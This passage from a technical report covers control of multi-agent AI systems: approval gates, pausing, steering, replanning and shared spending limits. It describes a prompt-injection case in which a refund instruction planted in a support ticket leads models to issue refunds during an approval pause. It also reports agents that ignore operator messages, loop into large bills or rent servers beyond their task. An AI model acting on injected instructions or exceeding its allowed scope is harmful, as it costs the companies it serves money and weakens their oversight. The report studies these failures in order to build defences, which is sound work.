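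The measurements also depend on how a request reaches the model. Khan first queried all five models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls. They didn't combine two harmless reads there either, so the low rates weren't evidence of caution. Llama's rate rose from almost nothing to 8% when Khan queried it through a different provider. If a company changes providers, its agents could begin to act in parallel even if it keeps the same model.

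Risky combinations were far less common in more natural work. In customer-service episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Khan did not write, GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns. In 71 of those turns, the model requested at least one consequential action, but never together with a harmless read. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns with consequential actions, while Claude never did. This combination is more dangerous because approving or rejecting one action has no effect on the other.

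Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the type of task than on any general caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and announcing it, the model requested both together in all 500 runs. Paying an invoice and notifying the supplier would be another such job. Khan designed the test jobs to have two actions, but 39% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 30% of its airline tasks also need at least two consequential actions.

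An attacker can also cause the combination deliberately. When Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In the same kind of workflow as before, all 121 of these refunds went out during the pause. So the low rate in ordinary episodes offers little reassurance to a company whose agents read mail from strangers, as A does.

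Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work repeated on resume, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancelled work that continued. None of the five parallel-approval reports describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding on an approval, so public evidence for this failure, the most serious one, comes only from Khan's experiments. Operators might not notice this failure, or might blame the tool. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 13 reports because there is no count of the runs that went well.

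The trackers are also the best guide to what LangGraph's maintainers think. One maintainer opened an issue about steps with two pending approvals, which run again after only one has been answered. It was still open in July 2026, labelled as an enhancement request, though a partial fix has gone in. In January 2026 the maintainers also closed three bugs in the handling of parallel interrupts. They evidently accept that some of this handling is incomplete, but that doesn't show that they think a pause should hold back every branch. Khan leaves it to them to judge which of the behaviours are bugs.

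### What durable execution does and does not fix

A natural response to repeated effects is to run agents on a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed step in a journal and uses that record to resume after a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind.

Temporal prevented the repeated effect. Khan had a workflow perform an effect and wait for approval, then shut down the program running it and forced a new one to rebuild the workflow from its journal. The new program used the recorded result of the finished step instead of performing the step again. This protection starts when the result enters the journal. If C1's machine fails after the bank accepts a payment but before the engine records it, the journal won't show that the payment happened. Khan had switched off automatic retries, so the test didn't cover that case.

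The other failures remained. An effect in a parallel branch still occurred while the workflow was waiting for a decision, although Temporal has never claimed that waiting in one branch pauses the rest. Cancellation depended on heartbeats, the periodic signals that a running step sends to the engine and through which it receives cancel orders. A step that sent heartbeats stopped before producing its effect, but a blocking step that sent none completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Effects also occurred after a timeout. Temporal documents both the cancellation and the timeout behaviour, so a developer can plan for them, for instance by adding heartbeats to C1's bank call.

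Restate, a competing engine, distinguishes pausing from cancelling. *A remote control for your agents* (Restate, 2026) explains that a cancel order appears in the agent's code as an error that the code can catch. The agent can then clean up and carry out compensations, which are actions that reverse earlier steps, before the run ends for good. For C1, this could mean withdrawing a transfer that the bank has scheduled but not yet sent. A cancelled run may therefore cause several new effects before it ends.

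A pause doesn't start any such clean-up. Restate suggests pausing runs when a database is down for maintenance, or when a bug makes them fail and retry repeatedly. The operator can pause every run of a service with one command, deploy a fix and resume. If the bank announced an hour of maintenance, a pause would suit C1, while a cancel would discard useful work. According to the post, paused runs continue exactly where they stopped, but it doesn't cover a tool call already in progress when the pause arrives. A buyer should test that case, because an engine that abandons the call and repeats it on resume could pay an invoice twice.

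Restate can also restart a finished run from a chosen step. In its example, three people have approved an insurance claim when a currency bug makes the payout fail. The operator fixes the bug and restarts from just before the conversion, which keeps the three approvals. This saves the reviewers' time, but an old approval can then apply to a new result. If C restarted this way and the corrected code produced a different account number, the journal would hold a valid approval for a payment that nobody had reviewed. LangChain's rule for approvals in outside systems is safer here because it requires a new approval when a request changes.

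Saving an agent's state does not by itself prevent two copies of the agent from acting at once. Restate's *why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* describes a process that is presumed dead but wakes up and keeps writing while its replacement runs. Restate sells an alternative to checkpointing, but the problem is real, and the late bank call in the earlier example is a small version of it. Preventing it requires a mechanism that can recognise the old process and refuse its work.

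### An external gate

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each effect may go ahead. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the identity of the run, a key that names the effect, and a note of whether the effect needs approval. For a payment by C1 the key might be "pay invoice 4711". The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
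2. If the gate has already released this effect for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the operator has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. If LangGraph repeats the step that paid the deposit, the second rule blocks the new request because it has the same key. If a thread survives a cancel order and sends a payment request afterwards, the first rule, which Khan calls a fence, blocks it. The framework still repeats steps and leaves threads running, but the repeated and late requests no longer reach the bank.

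The sibling leak needs more care from the operator. The gate holds C1's email only if someone has marked that type of email as needing approval. Even then, the email and the payment are separate decisions, so rejecting the payment does not reject the email. Meanwhile, the rest of the run continues, including steps that read data, so C1 can go on planning with figures that the pending decision may change.

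Khan argues that when an approval and another effect fall in the same round, a framework has only three options. It can make the effects wait for one another and lose the benefit of running them in parallel, let the second effect through, or have something outside the round's own schedule decide on each effect. A framework could build in the third option itself, but a company can use one external gate across several frameworks without waiting for each to change. LangChain already recommends a similar approach for companies with their own approval systems, in which the workflow submits the job to the outside system, saves the job's identifier, and checks its status there after resuming.

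The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an effect and differ between separate payments. If the software generates a new key at each attempt, the gate can't recognise a duplicate. If two invoices in the same run share a key, the gate will block the second, though that error is at least visible. If C1 crashes after the gate releases a payment but before the request reaches the bank, the gate will block the retry as a duplicate, and someone will have to check with the bank whether the money moved.

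The gate also can't call back an action it has already released. If the operator cancels while an approved payment is on its way to the bank, the payment may still go through after the run shows as cancelled. So the fourth guarantee covers only effects that had not passed the gate when the operator gave the order.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. Khan had every held action rejected, so the experiment showed only that the gate could block actions. In a smaller test with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 consequential actions across 20 τ-bench retail episodes. It added about 1.1 milliseconds to each action, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Writing the gate's decisions to disk, so that they survive a crash, raises the delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Waiting for a human decision would take far longer.

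Khan also used formal methods to check the gate's rules, and describes two bugs found during development. In one, a second request for a held payment could have made the gate release the payment twice. The proofs cover a model of the gate's decision logic, so they can't show that a company has connected its tools correctly.

The design depends mainly on that connection. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation: every effect has to pass through the control point. The code that connects a tool to the gate takes only 22 lines of Python, and Khan did not have to modify any framework. Finding every tool that needs it is harder. If C1 has an old script that uploads payment files directly, the gate can't hold those payments because they never reach it. Models can also open such gaps. Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs, and a harness that passes unknown names to a general-purpose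 handler might carry out those calls without sending them through the gate.

In Khan's stronger option, the operating system enforces the route. Linux can restrict a tool's process so that the gate is the only network address it can reach, and other Linux features can block writes to shared files. A forgotten script then fails with an error the first time someone runs it, instead of silently making a payment. Khan tested these restrictions with harmless local effects. In a real system, a process restricted to the gate can't reach the bank, so another component would presumably have to make the released payment. That component would hold the bank credentials and need its own protection.

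A gate of this kind controls when an effect may happen and how many times, but not whether its details are right. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's kit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks each call's values against a rule and refuses the call if the check fails. Unless the company adds its own check, an agent allowed to use the payment tool is therefore allowed to pay any amount to any account. C1 could wait for approval, pay exactly once, and still send the money to the wrong account.

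## Can running agents be given new instructions or a new plan?

Stopping C1 would prevent a payment to the wrong account but also delay every correct payment behind it. An operator who knows the right account can instead try to correct the run by sending an operator message to one agent or giving a whole subtree a new plan.

### How a message reaches a running agent

Some products let the user choose whether a message joins the work in progress or waits for it to finish. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes both options for the company's coding agent. "Steer", the default, sends the message into the active turn, the agent's current stretch of work. "Queue" saves it for the next turn, and until then the user can edit it, delete it or move it into the active turn.

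Even a steered message has to wait for a gap in the agent's work. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the sequence:

1. The model requests one or more tool calls.
2. The harness executes the whole batch.
3. The harness signals the end of the turn.
4. It collects any steering messages that arrived in the meantime.
5. It adds them to the context as user messages and calls the model again.

If C1's model has just requested ten payments, a message about the new account will reach it after the tenth. OpenClaw also has three modes that don't steer:

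| Mode | What happens to the run | What happens to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | It continues. | The model receives it with the next call. |
| Followup | It continues to its end. | It starts a later turn. |
| Collect | It continues to its end. | OpenClaw merges it with other compatible messages into one later turn. |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts it. | The newest message starts a new turn. |

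The interrupt mode effectively cancels the agent's current work and then gives it a new instruction, so a payment already under way could still go through after the cancellation.

Some agents can't take a message in the middle of a turn. According to OpenClaw's *Steer*, this is true of the external coding agents that OpenClaw runs through a protocol called ACP. A steering command for one of these agents waits until the turn ends, unless the user cancels the turn first. If an ordinary OpenClaw agent has already finished, the steering command starts a new turn.

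Steering also leaves the run's tool permissions unchanged. If the operator tells C1 to stop paying a supplier, C1 can still call the payment tool, and the model may not comply, as with a halt request.

### Why sub-agents may not hear of the change

OpenClaw's steering command reaches only the active run of the current session. If the operator gives R the supplier's new bank details, C and C1 don't receive them. By default, an OpenClaw sub-agent starts without its parent's conversation history, so someone has to send it any later change.

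Older releases of OpenClaw let the operator message a sub-agent directly with a `send` command and redirect its run with a `steer` command. OpenClaw still listed both in release 2026.5.7, but the commands remaining on its current page, *Sub-agent slash command*, only list sub-agents and show their details and logs. An operator can watch an ordinary sub-agent and may be able to stop it. To type instructions to it, the operator needs a persistent session that was created as visible, according to OpenClaw.

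Agents can still pass messages to one another. OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes `sessions_send`, a tool that can steer another session's active work or start a separate turn there. But sub-agents lack such tools by default, so C may be unable to pass on a message from R. In Claude Code, an agent can message its sub-agents and other sessions, but Anthropic says the recipient gets only the text of the message, not the sender's history or files. If R writes "use the new account" and leaves out the number, C can't look it up in R's context. An operator should therefore write a correction that makes sense on its own and check that each affected agent has received it.

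### How instructions can be forged or lost

The harness labels operator messages and supplier emails differently in the model's context, but the model still has to follow the labels. This is a particular problem in the invoice run, because a fraudster trying to redirect a payment would send A the same kind of notice of new bank details as a genuine supplier.

As precautions, OpenClaw attaches the sender's identity to messages from shared channels and lets an administrator prevent one user from steering another's turn. Its documentation also classes a sub-agent's output as evidence, which can't override the user's instructions. That matters if A repeats a fraudulent notice in its report to R, but the model may still act on the notice despite the label. It would be safer to keep account numbers in a supplier register that only authorised staff can change, and have the payment gateway check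 each payment against it.

A genuine instruction can also disappear. Compaction may drop it from the history, which is what Yue believed happened to her instruction not to delete mail. A queue can also shorten messages before they reach the model. By default, OpenClaw caps its queue at 20 messages and summarizes any overflow. A summary might keep the news that a supplier has changed banks but lose the account number.

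One remedy is to store the current plan outside the context and have the harness include it in full with every call. Repeating a 200-token plan over 450 calls would cost about two cents at the price Park and colleagues paid for rereading stored context.

### How well agents adapt to a change midway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can act on a message that arrives mid-task. The researchers took 165 web tasks from an existing benchmark, covering online shopping, maps, a discussion forum, a coding site and web shop management. An AI model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message, and the researchers checked that the agent needed the later message to get the right answer.

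The message could add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. For each task, Zou and colleagues first recorded a full run on the initial request. They then replayed it to the 60% point, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They measured success against the number of actions the agent took after the message:

SR(*k*) = tasks completed within *k* actions of the message / all tasks

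This table shows the results when the message added a requirement. The comparison runs never received the message, but the researchers judged them against the same final goal.

| Model | Completed without the message | Completed with the message | Extra output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 73 of 165 | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 165 | 63 of 165 | 1,699 |
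| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 of 165 | 49 of 165 | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 14 of 165 | 44 of 165 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 of 165 | 36 of 165 | 89 |

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. The average number of actions per task changed by less than one for every model, so the extra usage was mainly text. The increase was largest on tasks the agent failed with or without the message, where Haiku produced about 2,600 extra tokens. This suggests that a replan going badly can use up a budget with little visible activity.

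A correction is closer to the invoice case. Opus, the best of the six models, completed 89 of 165 tasks with the message and only 4 without it. A mid-run correction therefore helps a great deal, but Opus still failed 46% of the time. The messages also did some harm in the tests with an added requirement, where each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message.

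Some of the tasks may have been too hard, so the interruption may not explain every failure. Zou and colleagues did not compare these runs with agents that had full instructions from the start. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. Although the agent could acknowledge the message, it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its answer described the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated the route. C could make the same mistake by confirming the new account number and then submitting a payment file that contains the old one. The operator should check the file, because C's reply is weak evidence that the number in it has changed.

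### Replanning the invoice run

Suppose a supplier changes banks during the run. C's list contains 40 payments, four of them to this supplier. C1 has already submitted 12 payments, including one to the supplier's old account. None of the OpenClaw or Replit commands above replans a tree, so the operator has to combine smaller controls:

1. Confirm the change with the supplier, using a telephone number already on file.
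2. Pause C and C1, and block the payment tool in case a batch of payments is still in progress. The other agents don't use account numbers, so they can continue.
3. Correct the supplier register, then give C a new goal, numbered plan 2: pay the supplier's remaining invoices to the new account.
4. Decide whether to keep, restart or cancel each agent in the subtree.
5. Have the harness refuse any result or payment request from C's subtree that still carries plan 1.
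6. Check the revised payment list, reopen the payment tool and let C's subtree continue.

In step 4, the operator can keep an agent whose context doesn't contain the outdated fact. If the context does contain it and the agent's task still matters, restarting the agent is usually safer, because the fact could otherwise resurface, as the old starting point did on the map. The operator should cancel any agent whose task isn't part of the new plan.

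C1 has the old payment list, so the operator restarts it with a new list. C also has the old number, but restarting it would lose its work on the other suppliers, so the operator might keep C and have it rebuild the four affected entries from the register. If the company decided to make the remaining payments by hand, C1 would have no task left and the operator would cancel it.

The plan numbers let the gateway and the harness refuse work that was already in progress when the plan changed. If C1's old process resumes and submits a payment, the request carries plan number 1 and the gateway refuses it. The harness has to attach the number, because a model might copy the wrong one. Any agent the operator keeps also needs the new number, or the harness will refuse its good results. The numbers apply only to C's subtree, so B can keep reporting matched invoices without any change.

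However, the plan number should not be part of the key that Khan's gate uses to recognise duplicate payments. Otherwise, the gate would treat the same invoice under plan 2 as a new payment and let the company pay it twice.

A new plan can't undo the payment C1 has already sent to the old account. Someone has to ask the bank or the supplier what happened to it before the company pays that invoice again. The other 11 payments stand. Of the remaining 28, three go to the new account and 25 don't change. Cancelling the whole run would have delayed those 25 for no reason.

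Parts of this procedure already exist. An OpenClaw stop command can include the identifier of its target session, and OpenClaw refuses the command if another session has since replaced that one. Older OpenClaw documentation describes how the harness keeps sub-agents' results from a previous run out of the current one, but this wouldn't catch a result that becomes outdated when the plan changes within a single run. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a more complete version for teams of industrial robots. That version keeps a hierarchy of tasks, records committed work and limits repairs to the part of the mission that a disturbance affects.

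Zou and colleagues tested single agents, and their messages never invalidated finished work, so their experiments don't show how well a tree of agents would carry out such a procedure.

### Steering an agent away from a bad action

Replanning starts with a person who knows that something has changed, but more often software has to respond immediately to a single bad action. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent steps outside its job, only 11% said their companies block the action automatically, while 38% wait for a person to approve it and 24% just log it.

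The security company Check Point recommends refusing an agent's unsafe action and offering it a safe alternative. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, Check Point would still stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. But it considers overeager agents a more common problem, such as one that meets an obstacle and tries to use a tool it shouldn't. Shutting that agent down also ends its useful work, and if this happens too often, users may look for ways around the security software.

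Check Point says that in its experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. Check Point is a vendor that promotes this approach, its experiments took place in a research setting, and ETN gives no figures from them.

*Environment Steering* (2026) does report figures for a similar method. Its software tracks where data comes from and applies fixed rules about where that data may go. When an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it and sends the agent the rule, the relevant records, an explanation and a list of safe sources. The agent can then revise the action and try again.

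In the invoice run, a rule might require every account number to come from the supplier register. If C1 tried to pay an account number that A had found in an email, the software would block the payment, show C1 where the number came from and direct C1 to the register. C1 could then look up the correct number and continue.

In a comparison with nine other defences on four safety benchmarks, this approach reduced the share of successful attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. It also raised task success by up to 12.7%. The prototype needs rules for each task, which the researchers generated partly automatically with a language model. If a rule were missing, a bad action would presumably go through without any refusal or advice.

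The agent's cooperation matters less here than with an ordinary operator message, because the payment doesn't go out even if C1 ignores the advice. Protection is weaker when another model decides whether to allow an action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and proposes another action from the same state. With unlimited attempts, the agent may eventually propose an action that the guardrail model wrongly allows. Limiting the number of retries and then pausing the agent would reduce that risk.

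Many actions need neither a refusal nor a new plan. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests how well a model decides whether an agent should continue, show its progress, ask a question, request approval or escalate. The benchmark instructs the model not to involve a person merely because an action has a commit point. The model should let an action proceed if it is confident and the action is internal, reversible and free, needs no special privileges and rests on current evidence. Marking an invoice as matched could meet these conditions, but paying one could not.

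### Graded autonomy

An operator can also reduce what an agent may do without stopping it. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes five levels of permission, called gears: *obs*, *sug*, *plan*, *exec* and *int*. The first four names appear to stand for observe, suggest, plan and execute, and *int* may refer to intervention. A control system chooses the gear and falls back when certain events occur. It also places each agent in one of four higher-level states: stable, meta, assisted and regulated.

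Gears would suit the replan above. Instead of pausing C, the operator could shift it from executing to planning, so that it could rebuild the payment list but not submit anything. C would return to executing after someone had checked the new list. This works only if the gear changes C's tool permissions, since an instruction to "only plan" is just another operator message. C1 would also need to change gear, or it could keep paying from the old list.

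Ramaswamy and Wang tested their system in 10,000 simulated episodes of a robotic assembly cell with three agents, basing fault sizes on measurements of real robot arms. It detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and did so 3.5 times faster. These figures measure fault detection in robots, so they don't show whether a lower gear preserves more useful work than a pause, or whether the scheme works for software agents such as C. Sensors can measure how far a robot arm has drifted from its position, but detecting a wrong account number requires comparing it with the register.

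## How is one spending limit enforced across many agents?

The seven agents in the invoice run share a 20-dollar budget, and several may be spending it at once. To enforce the limit, software outside the agents has to add up what all of them spend and refuse a call before it goes out, because the provider charges for every call it processes.

### What drives the cost of a run

Microsoft has built a system, TokenOps, to control what a run costs while the run is still going. Its account of the system starts from the bill, which is a sum over all the model calls in the run:

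cost of a run = Σ<sub>calls</sub> (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

calls in a run = loop depth × fan-out

Loop depth is the number of steps an agent takes in sequence, and fan-out is the number of sub-agents working in parallel. If each of the seven agents takes 60 steps, the run makes 420 calls.

Long loops cost more than this suggests because every call rereads the agent's whole context. Park and colleagues found that cost can therefore grow with the square of the number of tool calls. If each step adds *k* tokens, an agent that takes *N* steps rereads *kN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step and the prices given earlier, the rereading costs about $2.20 over 100 steps and about $8.80 over 200. One agent looping for 200 steps could use almost half of the invoice run's budget, although none of its calls would reread more than nine cents' worth of context.

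### Why a monthly cap doesn't stop one run

Companies usually limit spending by person, team or API key, the credential that identifies a customer to a model provider. Uber, for example, spent its annual AI budget in four months and now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month per coding tool, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*. Suppose the invoice run uses a key with a $1,500 cap, and other work has already spent $200. The run could spend $1,300, or 65 times its own budget, before the cap stopped it. The cap would also block every other run that used the key.

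An operator could avoid part of this problem by creating a new key, capped at $20, for each run. Microsoft acknowledges that LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, can cap a whole loop if all its calls share a key. But a run may use several keys and providers, and its sub-agents may run on different machines, so the gateway's count for one key may include only part of the run's spending.

Some caps also rely on delayed counts of spending. According to InfoQ (2026), cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind actual spending. In a forum post titled *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a Google Gemini user reports that a research agent kept working for 92 hours after it had reported an error. The user had set a cap of 8 euros but owed 138. This is one customer's account, but it is consistent with a delayed count.

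Other accounts have no effective cap. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) about an agent that spent $1,000 in one weekend. His account automatically bought another $1,000 of tokens when it ran low, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. Many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but he has no limit.

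### Runaway spending on record

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case that closely resembles the invoice run, from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling anomalies in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix it. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. That is more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, so an alert delayed by 30 minutes could have arrived after half the money had been spent.

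Model calls are not always the main expense. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent assigned to scan a hobbyist network. It rented five large AWS servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894. A token limit would have covered almost none of this spending, because the money went on servers. The operator needed a spending limit on the cloud account or on the tool that rented the servers.

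The most systematic evidence comes from *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which catalogues 63 confirmed overruns that users of open-source agent software reported between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. The catalogue also includes 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Of the 110 entries in total, 27 are attributed to retry loops and 11 to delegation to sub-agents. Two people classified the entries independently and agreed well on which were confirmed incidents, but only moderately on the causes. Khan searched for projects with budget problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across products but not how common they are.

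Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* repeats an online story about a larger sum, in which four agents talked to one another for eleven days and spent $47,000. The story comes from a Medium post that a news site later picked up, so it is much weaker evidence than the catalogue.

### How TokenOps controls a run

TokenOps gives each run an identifier and attaches it to every call made for that run, including calls by sub-agents and other services. A thin layer of code around the model client checks the run's spending before each call. After the call, it records the actual cost in a ledger, along with the agent and step that incurred it.

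An early version had a bug that could occur in any fleet. Microsoft's test ran a research agent and a summarizing agent in separate processes, with a shared budget of $2. Each process kept its own count of spending in memory, starting at zero, so each agent could spend the full $2 and still pass every check. In the invoice run, seven such counters would let the agents spend $140 on a $20 budget.

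Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that all the agents share. When the research agent finished, its spending was already in the ledger, so the summarizer could use only what was left.

The controls become stricter as a run approaches its limit:

1. **Steer.** At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model or shortens its prompt. It can also add a message that tells the agent to answer from what it already has.
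2. **Cap the output.** If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the length of the model's reply.
3. **Halt.** When spending reaches the budget, TokenOps refuses every later call in the run until an operator resumes it.

For the invoice run, steering would begin at $16. Once the run had spent $19.50, 50 cents would remain. A typical call would use about three cents of that on input, leaving enough for a reply of about 21,000 tokens. Ordinary code makes all of these decisions, so the halt is an enforced stop, but the steering message is only an operator message.

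Microsoft tested the system in 27 trials on two existing agent frameworks, browser-use and MetaGPT, and compared it with no cost control at all:

| | No control | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per run | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Runs that finished within the cap | 18 of 27 (67%) | 26 of 27 (96%) |

Mean cost fell by 78.9%. These are the builders' own results from a small test in which each run cost a few cents. The test didn't compare steering with a plain hard limit, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from steering. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost limit doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A run that ends early with a poor summary could cost little and stay within the cap, so a company should check answer quality before counting the 78.9% as a saving.

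### How simultaneous calls exceed a limit

A shared ledger works for agents that take turns, as the two in Microsoft's test did, but agents that run in parallel can still overspend. Suppose the invoice run has spent $17 of its $20 when A, B1 and B2 each request a call that could cost up to $2. Each call fits within the remaining $3, but the three together could cost $6.

If the software doesn't reserve money for each call in advance, it checks the call only against recorded spending. The ledger shows $17 at all three checks, and $17 + $2 is within the limit, so all three calls go ahead. If each costs the full $2, the run ends at $23.

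With reservation, the software sets aside a call's maximum cost before it sends the call:

1. A asks for $2. The ledger has $17 spent and nothing reserved, so the total would be $19. A's call goes ahead and the ledger reserves $2.
2. B1 asks for $2. The total would be $21, so B1 has to wait.
3. B2 asks for $2 and has to wait for the same reason.
4. A's call turns out to cost 50 cents. The ledger records that amount and releases the other $1.50.
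5. B1 asks again. The total would now be $19.50, so its call goes ahead.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let *B* be the budget, *m* the most that one call can cost, and *n* the largest number of calls that can be in progress at once. Without reservation, the software admits a call whenever recorded spending is at most *B* − *m*. When it admits the last call, up to *n* − 1 others may be in progress, and none of them is in the ledger yet. The final total is therefore at most

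(*B* − *m*) + *nm* = *B* + (*n* − 1)*m*

For three calls of up to $2 and a budget of $20, the worst case is $24, which happens if the recorded spending is exactly $18 when the calls start. With reservation, the software admits a call only if

spent + reserved + *m* ≤ *B*

and the total can't exceed *B* unless a call costs more than its stated maximum.

Checking the budget and reserving part of it have to be a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the check before either had reserved anything. Khan tested this with sub-agents that spent from one budget at the same time. When the check and the charge were separate steps, the group overspent in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which lets only one agent check and reserve at a time, kept the group within the limit in all 30 runs.

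Khan also wrote a budget library in the programming language Rust that makes this mistake harder to make. A parent agent that gives part of its budget to a sub-agent can no longer use that part, and code that tries to spend it twice won't compile. The locked counter did equally well in the test, so the library's advantage is that it protects against a developer forgetting the lock.

Microsoft's post describes checking each call's worst-case cost but doesn't mention reserving that amount, so parallel agents under TokenOps might still exceed a limit in this way. The post cites documentation on spend reservation in LiteLLM, so some gateways may already offer it.

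### What reservation costs

The drawback is that most calls cost far less than their maximum. The typical call described earlier costs about 4.4 cents, but if its output limit is 64,000 tokens, the worst case is about $1.44, or 33 times as much. If the seven invoice agents each had one such call in progress, they would tie up about $10 to spend 31 cents. Near the end of the budget, agents would have to wait for one another even though the remaining money would easily cover all their calls.

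Lowering the output limit is the easiest remedy. At 4,000 tokens, the worst-case cost falls to about 12 cents. An agent that needs to write a long report can request a higher limit for that one call.

Better estimates also reduce the amount reserved but not spent. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A method that learned from earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1 times. Exact token counts brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For a customer who pays afterwards, the unused reservation only causes delays. A customer with a prepaid account has to keep real money there to cover it. Khan estimates this at $3,000 a day for a company with 1,000 runs a day at an average of 50 cents each.

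The method also assumes that each call has a known maximum cost. Some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the customer pays for but that the output limit doesn't cover. Khan found that first estimates for such models could be wrong by a factor of ten, and recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control. Interrupted calls cause a smaller error. If an operator cancels a reply partway through, the provider may never report how many tokens it used, and a ledger that records nothing for that call will understate the total spent.

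### Dividing a budget down the tree

A single limit for the run still lets one agent use up the whole budget. If A gets stuck on a long mail thread, C1 may have no money left when the payments are due. Two recent designs set limits at each level of the delegation tree.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that counts each use of a resource against the limits of the agent responsible and all of its ancestors. Suppose the root agent R may make 450 model calls, its sub-agent B 150, and B's sub-agent B1 80. A call by B1 counts toward all three limits. If B2, another sub-agent of B, has used most of B's 150 calls, B1 may have to stop before it reaches 80. R's limit covers the whole tree, however many agents the others start.

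Agent libOS also has rules for calls that go wrong. Before a call, the runtime records the most it could use. Afterwards, it settles that reservation in one of three ways:

- If the call finished, the runtime charges what it actually used.
- If the call certainly never started, the runtime releases the reservation.
- If the runtime can't tell, for example because the machine crashed just after sending the request, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement.

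The last rule may waste part of the budget, but it's safer than counting a lost call as free. A runtime that did that could crash and retry repeatedly while its ledger stayed at zero.

These counters cover quantities such as calls, tokens, bytes and processor time, but not money. The runtime also counts a call and its automatic retries as one call, so its figures can differ from the provider's bill. To enforce a $20 limit, the company would have to add prices to the counters and count every request the provider charges for.

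*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon in which parent agents lend part of their budget to their children. The budget is called fuel and is counted in model calls. If R starts with 450 calls, it might lend 100 to A, 150 to B and 100 to C, and keep 100. B could then lend 60 each to B1 and B2 and keep 30. R can't lend more than it has left, and it gets a child's loan back when the child retires. Starting more agents therefore divides the fuel without adding to it, unlike in TokenOps, where the $2 budgets are copied.

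L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved that after a parent makes a set of loans,

Σ (children's limits) + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's original limit

The proof covers one set of loans. L3M doesn't yet have a proof for a whole run, with repeated loans and returns.

Fuel is also a poor measure of cost. R's 450 calls would cost about $20 at the typical price, but about $650 if every call ran to an output limit of 64,000 tokens. A company could lend dollars in the same way, as long as it reserved each call's maximum cost.

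Lending works well when the operator can predict what each part of the tree will need. B1 and B2 never compete for the same money, so their calls can't overshoot a shared limit. But B1 may run out while B2 has plenty left, and B then has to lend more or wait for B2 to finish. Charging every ancestor lets agents share more freely, but each call then requires updates to several counters. The invoice run could sensibly combine the two methods by setting aside enough for C's subtree, which comes last and matters most, and letting the other agents share the rest.

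### Exact and approximate counters

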